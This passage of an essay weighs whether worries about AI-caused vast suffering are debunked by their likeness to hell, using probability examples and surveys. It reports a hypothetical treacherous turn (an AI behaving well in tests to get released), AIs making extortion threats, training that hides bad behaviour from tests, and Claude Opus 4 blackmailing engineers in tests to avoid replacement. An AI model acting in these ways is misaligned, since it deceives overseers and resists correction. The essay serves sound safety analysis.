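For example, suppose that before asking any experts, a person thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that the danger is real, or 20 in 1,000 possible futures. Suppose too that experts would worry in half of the futures where the danger is real and in a tenth of the others. They would then worry in 10 of the 20 futures where it is real and in 98 of the 980 where it isn't. If the person learns that experts are worried, the chance that the danger is real rises to 10 in 108, or about 9 per cent.

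Now suppose that images of hell make experts more likely to worry whether or not the danger is real, so that they worry in three quarters of the futures where it is real and in half of those where it is not. The same worry then raises the chance of real danger to only about 3 per cent.

| | Imagery has no effect | Imagery makes everyone readier to worry |
|---|---|---|
| Danger real (20 futures) | Experts worry in 10 | Experts worry in 15 |
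| Danger not real (980 futures) | Experts worry in 98 | Experts worry in 490 |
| Chance of danger, given worry | 10 ÷ 108, about 9% | 15 ÷ 505, about 3% |

A 2 per cent chance is the same as odds of 1 to 49, and the experts' worry multiplies those odds by how many times likelier the worry is when the danger is real than when it is not. In the first case the worry is five times likelier, so the odds become 5 to 49, or about 9 per cent. In the second it is 1.5 times likelier, so they become 1.5 to 49, or about 3 per cent. If experts would worry equally often either way, the chance would stay at 2 per cent. The debunking argument can therefore cancel the effect of the experts' worry, but it cannot show that the danger is less likely than it seemed before anyone asked them.

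The number of worried experts may also matter less than it seems. Two experts who formed their views independently, each with a factor of five, would raise the chance to about 34 per cent. If both got the idea from the same films and sermons, the second expert's view adds very little evidence.

The likeness to hell does not, however, affect the strength of an argument that people can check for themselves. If a good argument triples the odds, it raises the 3 per cent to about 8 per cent, wherever its author got the idea. A critic can reply that the imagery makes such arguments seem better than they are, or that the original 2 per cent also came from stories. Both are possible, and both are reasons to check the arguments carefully and ask where the starting figure came from.

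### What is left without the religion

The worry about AI does not depend on sin, judgment, hatred or eternity. The victims need not be sinners, so they could be anyone who can suffer, including animals and perhaps computer programs. Nobody has to think that they deserve it, and their suffering could be a side effect or a means to something else. An s-risk also does not have to last forever. The worry requires only that a very large number of beings suffer badly and that nobody is both able and willing to stop it.

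A future with vast suffering, whatever the cause, need not resemble hell as closely as one in which an AI hates, judges and torments billions of people. It is also more likely, because it includes that case and every other way vast suffering could come about.

AM keeps its captives alive because it wants to hurt them, though, and an AI without hatred would lack that motive. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that an AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you", but could use your atoms for something else. An AI like that seems more likely to kill people than to torment them. So anyone who fears vast suffering has to explain why an AI without hatred would keep so many beings alive, or create new ones, and why their lives would be so bad.

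### Three routes that need no hatred

The first explanation is conflict. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026), an essay David Althaus posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, reviews the usual reasons why countries fight when both would do better with a deal. For example, each side may exaggerate its strength to get better terms, or neither may be able to guarantee that it will keep its word.

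Suppose one powerful AI cares about the happiness of conscious beings and another only wants resources. The second could threaten to create a million suffering minds unless the first hands over some territory. If the first refuses, the second may carry out the threat so that others will believe it next time. It could do this without any grudge against the victims. According to Althaus's essay, wars between superintelligences could cause suffering far beyond anything people have imagined, and wars in space could last for an extraordinarily long time.

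But the objections to Roko's basilisk apply here too. Carrying out a threat takes resources, and there is little reason to threaten an AI that never gives in. AIs that can inspect each other's code may also find it easier than countries do to make agreements they cannot break. The essay's main examples of actors who refuse to compromise, such as ISIS and imperial Japan, are human fanatics, and an AI might not share their reasons.

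The second explanation is a near miss, in which people get an AI's goals almost right. An AI that cares about conscious beings might fill the universe with them, so a mistake about what to do with them could be terrible, whereas an AI that cares nothing for them has little reason to keep them around.

A small version of this has already happened. In 2019, OpenAI researchers were training a language model to write text that people liked, and a programming error reversed the sign of the reward. The model still wrote fluent English, but it learned to produce what the human raters had marked lowest, which was sexually explicit text. The researchers were asleep during the training and found out when it had finished.

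That mistake was easy to spot and fix, and the developers of a much more powerful system would presumably test it first. Most mistakes would also not reverse a goal so completely. An AI that misunderstood happiness might fill the universe with something dull or worthless that did not suffer. The idea of a near miss also suggests, awkwardly, that a half-successful attempt to give an AI good values could be worse than no attempt. People who take the idea seriously tend to conclude that designers should guard against this kind of error in particular rather than give up.

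The third explanation is that suffering could be a by-product. An AI might run huge numbers of simulated minds as workers, or simulate the Black Death to study humans, and the minds might suffer without it mattering to the AI. Factory farms are one precedent for large-scale suffering without malice. Evolution is another, since it has no intentions but produced animals that feel pain.

However, nobody knows whether a computer program can suffer. Even if one can, it might not need to suffer to do useful work. Pain helps animals avoid injury, but someone designing a mind might get the same result from a warning signal that does not hurt. It is an open question whether the most efficient minds would be unhappy.

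Althaus's essay also gives a more general reason to doubt that accidents are the main danger. As technology improves, people prevent more of the harms that nobody wants, such as deaths from starvation and infectious disease. In a very advanced civilisation, most of the remaining harm might therefore be deliberate. This would make the worst futures more like hell again, though the hatred could come from humans.

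### Vivid stories, huge stakes and failed prophecies

Critics of the worry have better arguments than its resemblance to hell. One is that vivid stories make people overestimate how likely something is. In one experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some people how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than a thousand people in the following year. They asked others about an earthquake in California causing a flood that drowned that many. The second group gave higher estimates, although the first group's question also covered floods caused by California earthquakes.

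AM's hatred, like the earthquake, gives the reader a cause to picture, so the torment seems more likely, even though each added detail makes the story less likely to come true. This effect can distort both how people judge an argument and how much they trust experts, so it is harder to deal with than the debunking argument. It helps to estimate the chance of vast suffering in general before thinking about any particular story.

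Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found many bold claims with little support. The papers also often described AI in human terms and presented the stakes as the highest possible, with phrases such as "going rogue". Bareis and colleagues think nobody can prove or disprove such scenarios, only judge how plausible they are. Their search dates from September 2024, so it missed the more recent experiments. The papers were mostly about AI escaping human control, but the criticism applies at least as well to torment scenarios, because those are usually more speculative.

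UBC's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* reports that people who thought the end was near and that humans were causing it saw more risk in global threats and supported more extreme action against them. People who thought divine forces were in control were less willing to support prevention. The link between apocalyptic belief and perceived risk fits the idea that apocalyptic stories inflate fear, but seeing a lot of danger could equally lead people to believe the end is near.

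Another criticism concerns the size of the stakes. If an outcome is bad enough, even a tiny chance of it can seem to outweigh everything else, as in Pascal's wager. *Effective Altruism, Disaster Prevention, and the Possibility of Hell*, another post on the Forum, uses this reasoning to criticize longtermists, who think improving the far future should be a moral priority. It argues that an AI catastrophe would be finitely bad, because the universe will not support life forever, but an eternal hell would be infinitely bad. So if a small chance of disaster is reason enough to act, longtermists should apparently spend their time saving souls.

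The post also argues that the chance of hell is not very small. In a 2020 survey, about 19 per cent of philosophers accepted or leaned towards belief in God. If a third of those believe in hell, that is about 6 per cent of a rather sceptical profession. More than three quarters of specialists in the philosophy of religion believed in God.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The share of philosophers who believe something is not the probability that it is true, and religious people may be more likely to study the philosophy of religion. Someone who applies the debunking argument to AI experts should apply it to these specialists as well. Still, anyone who says that s-risks deserve attention however unlikely they are does face the dilemma. They can escape it by saying how likely s-risks are and what people could do about them, and by accepting that a sufficiently unlikely danger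 can be ignored even if it would be terrible. A case for worrying that would fail if the stakes were a thousand times smaller depends very little on how likely the danger is.

A third criticism is that people have often predicted the end of the world and have always been wrong. When *The AI Messiah* started a discussion of this on the Forum, someone asked which earlier claims were supposed to be comparable. Religious prophecies have a hopeless record, but warnings about new technologies have a mixed one, since people were right to worry about nuclear weapons and about the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

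Failed predictions of extinction can also show only so much, because nobody would be around to record a successful one. This limit does not apply to predictions of vast suffering, because there would be plenty of witnesses if one came true. The failures of such predictions are therefore fair evidence against a new prediction made in the same way, for instance by reading dates out of scripture. They are much weaker evidence against a prediction based on how a particular kind of machine works.

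### Danaher on AI doom and sceptical theism

In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), John Danaher compares an argument in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) with the way sceptical theists defend God against the problem of evil.

Bostrom argues that testing an AI many times in a controlled environment, and releasing it only if it behaves well, may not show that it is safe. A dangerous AI might behave well in order to be released, then turn on people once it was strong enough, which he calls the treacherous turn. Danaher points out that sceptical theists reject the same kind of inference when they deny that an evil that seems pointless probably is pointless. Both arguments appeal to a mind so much greater than ours that we should not trust appearances.

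Danaher notes that God is supposed to be unlimited, while a superintelligence is only very powerful. God is also supposed to have made everything, so everything in the world is some evidence about him. But Danaher still thinks the likeness matters, because sceptical theism faces the objection that it proves too much, leaving people unsure even whether to save a dying child.

Bostrom's argument may prove too much in a similar way. An AI could also hide how clever it is, so for all anyone knows, a dangerous one already exists. Danaher's examples are Google's self-driving car and Watson, the IBM program that won a television quiz. He suggests two conclusions:

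- The argument is absurd, because it would make people distrust technology that has always worked, much as the philosopher David Hume pointed out that past sunrises cannot prove that the sun will rise tomorrow.
- The argument is right, and people should be even more worried than Bostrom is and stop all research on AI.

Danaher does not choose between them. He asks what standard people should use to decide which possibilities to take seriously, and says that legitimate concerns about AI survive his criticism. He also says he wants to "debug" the arguments, not ridicule them.

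The likeness to sceptical theism is more of a problem than the likeness to hell, because it concerns people's reasons, not just their mental images. It is especially awkward for someone who predicts torment. Danaher cites a philosopher who thinks sceptical theism undermines every argument for God, since all of them depend on some claim about what God would do. Similarly, someone who says that nobody can tell what a superintelligence wants cannot also be confident that it will want to hurt people.

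But researchers can experiment on an AI, which nobody can do with God. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes such experiments at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. When the researchers trained a model on situations very like their tests, it behaved much better in those tests but not in different ones. They warn that this kind of training can hide bad behaviour without removing much of it. So a model can seem safer than it is even if it is not plotting anything, and researchers can discover this by testing it in other ways. This gives them a reason to doubt a good test result, but not to doubt every possible result.

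### An attempt to separate the risk from the story

*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, a paper that an undergraduate in philosophy and religious studies posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares warnings from evangelical Christians, climate scientists and AI researchers. It recommends trusting people who use a reliable method and have often been right. Climate scientists do well by this test, since ten of seventeen older climate models got the amount of warming about right and all of them predicted some warming. Evangelicals do badly, and the paper places AI researchers closer to them than to climate scientists.

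The paper's evidence about AI is mostly a list of past disappointments. A British report found in 1973 that the field had not lived up to its promises, and a Japanese project that cost $850 million ended quietly in 1992. This part of the paper is now out of date. Commenters had already objected that recent forecasts were too cautious, and AI has made enormous progress since then. The early failures also show only that researchers expected clever machines too soon, not whether such machines would be safe.

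The paper is more useful where it tries to describe a danger from AI without the religious plot. In its scenario, people gradually hand economic decisions to many separate programs, rather than a single superintelligence taking over the world in a moment. These programs maximise profit, even when doing so harms people. The scenario has no saviour, last battle or paradise, but the paper's author still finds it frightening.

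This shows that people can discuss the risks of AI without borrowing from Revelation. It doesn't show that the gradual version is more likely than the sudden one, because a catastrophe can be sudden without being religious, as an asteroid impact would be. One commenter asked whether the scientist who first proposed the greenhouse effect, in 1824, had been a prophet, since he had a theory long before anyone could measure the warming. If some of the beings that the programs use for profit can feel pain, the gradual version also resembles the scenario in which vast suffering arises as a by-product.

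The author admits being extremely distrustful of anything that looks like a religious story, and not knowing how far this should count against AI researchers. A debunking argument can also apply to that distrust. Someone who rejects whatever sounds religious would reject a warning about an AI hell whether or not it was true, so their rejection is not much evidence against it.

### How belief in hell could help to create one

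Belief in hell may make people imagine a danger that is not there, but it could also make the danger greater if someone with a powerful AI decided that hell ought to exist.

Belief in hell is still common. *Religious and spiritual beliefs* (Smith, Cooperman and colleagues, 2025) reports on a large Pew Research Center survey from 2023 and 2024, in which 55 per cent of adults in the United States believed in a hell where people who lead bad lives and die without being sorry "are eternally punished". The figure was 82 per cent among evangelical Protestants and 25 per cent among people with no religious affiliation.

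Believing that God punishes people forever is very different from wanting to do it oneself. Althaus's essay reports a six-country survey about the second attitude, which asked whether, if hell did not exist, "we should create it" to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. Participants were counted only if they agreed with this, chose "forever" when asked how long the worst people should suffer unbearable pain, and said that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserved such pain forever. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11 to 14 per cent met all three conditions, compared with 19 to 25 per cent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

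One per cent of humanity is about 80 million people, so the answers are alarming if the participants meant them. They may not have, because agreeing with a strange statement in an online survey has no consequences, and many people gave inconsistent answers. Only 1,084 of the 3,082 participants met the conditions for inclusion, and the samples did not represent whole countries. Most of the participants in China were atheists or agnostics, so religion cannot be the only source of the wish to punish people forever.

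The essay suggests several ways an AI might act on such views. A fanatic might order it to make scripture come true. An AI too eager to please might act without an order. If its user expected to look down from paradise on the suffering of the damned, as Thomas Aquinas thought the blessed would, it might build both paradise and hell to match the user's beliefs, and perhaps pretend to be God.

All this is very speculative, since the fanatic would have to control an extremely powerful AI with nobody else able to stop them. The essay says that no serious theologian has ever recommended building a hell, and that most believers would regard it as blasphemy, since judgment belongs to God. But the resemblance to hell cannot count against this worry, because belief in hell would be one of the causes of the suffering. The AI could cause that suffering without hating anyone, by obeying or pleasing someone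 who did.

### Stories about evil AI as training data

Stories might also affect AI directly. A language model learns from an enormous amount of text, including a good deal of science fiction about murderous computers. When it has to act as an AI, it might behave like the AIs in those stories.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four versions of a fairly small model from scratch. The first version trained on ordinary text, and the second on the same text with most of the material about AI removed, including evil characters such as HAL 9000. The other two trained on the ordinary text plus extra documents, which showed AIs behaving badly for one version and well for the other. They then gave each version thousands of situations with two possible actions and counted how often it picked the bad one.

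| What the model read | Bad choices, topics covered by the extra documents | Bad choices, other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Training text about AI evidently makes some difference to how models act. But the extra bad examples had only a small effect, and none on topics they did not cover. After further training to make the models helpful and harmless, the one trained on bad examples even did better than the one trained on ordinary text, although Tice and colleagues found other ways of adding such documents that did lasting harm. They also removed factual and scholarly writing about AI along with the fiction, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the difference was due to stories.

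Anthropic reached a similar view after one of its models, Claude Opus 4, sometimes blackmailed engineers in tests to avoid being replaced. Euronews (2026) quotes the company as saying that the original source of the behaviour was internet text that portrays AI as evil. Kutasov and colleagues, a little more cautiously, think the model "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction, and fell back on it because its safety training had not prepared it for such situations. When they trained a model on stories about AIs that behave well, together with documents about its intended values, its rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent.

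Good stories can reduce blackmail even if bad stories didn't cause it, just as aspirin can cure a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of aspirin. Training the model on examples of good advice to people with moral dilemmas worked even better on similar tests, though it involved no stories about AI. Neither group of researchers tested for cruelty. Blackmail is a threat, but a model can make one to protect itself without aiming to make anyone suffer, so these results are more relevant to the route through conflict than to AM.

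If stories about evil machines do make real ones slightly worse, Ellison's readers have a new reason to be uneasy. The remedy would be to add good examples rather than suppress his story. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, adding such examples reduced bad choices much more than removing discussion of AI did.
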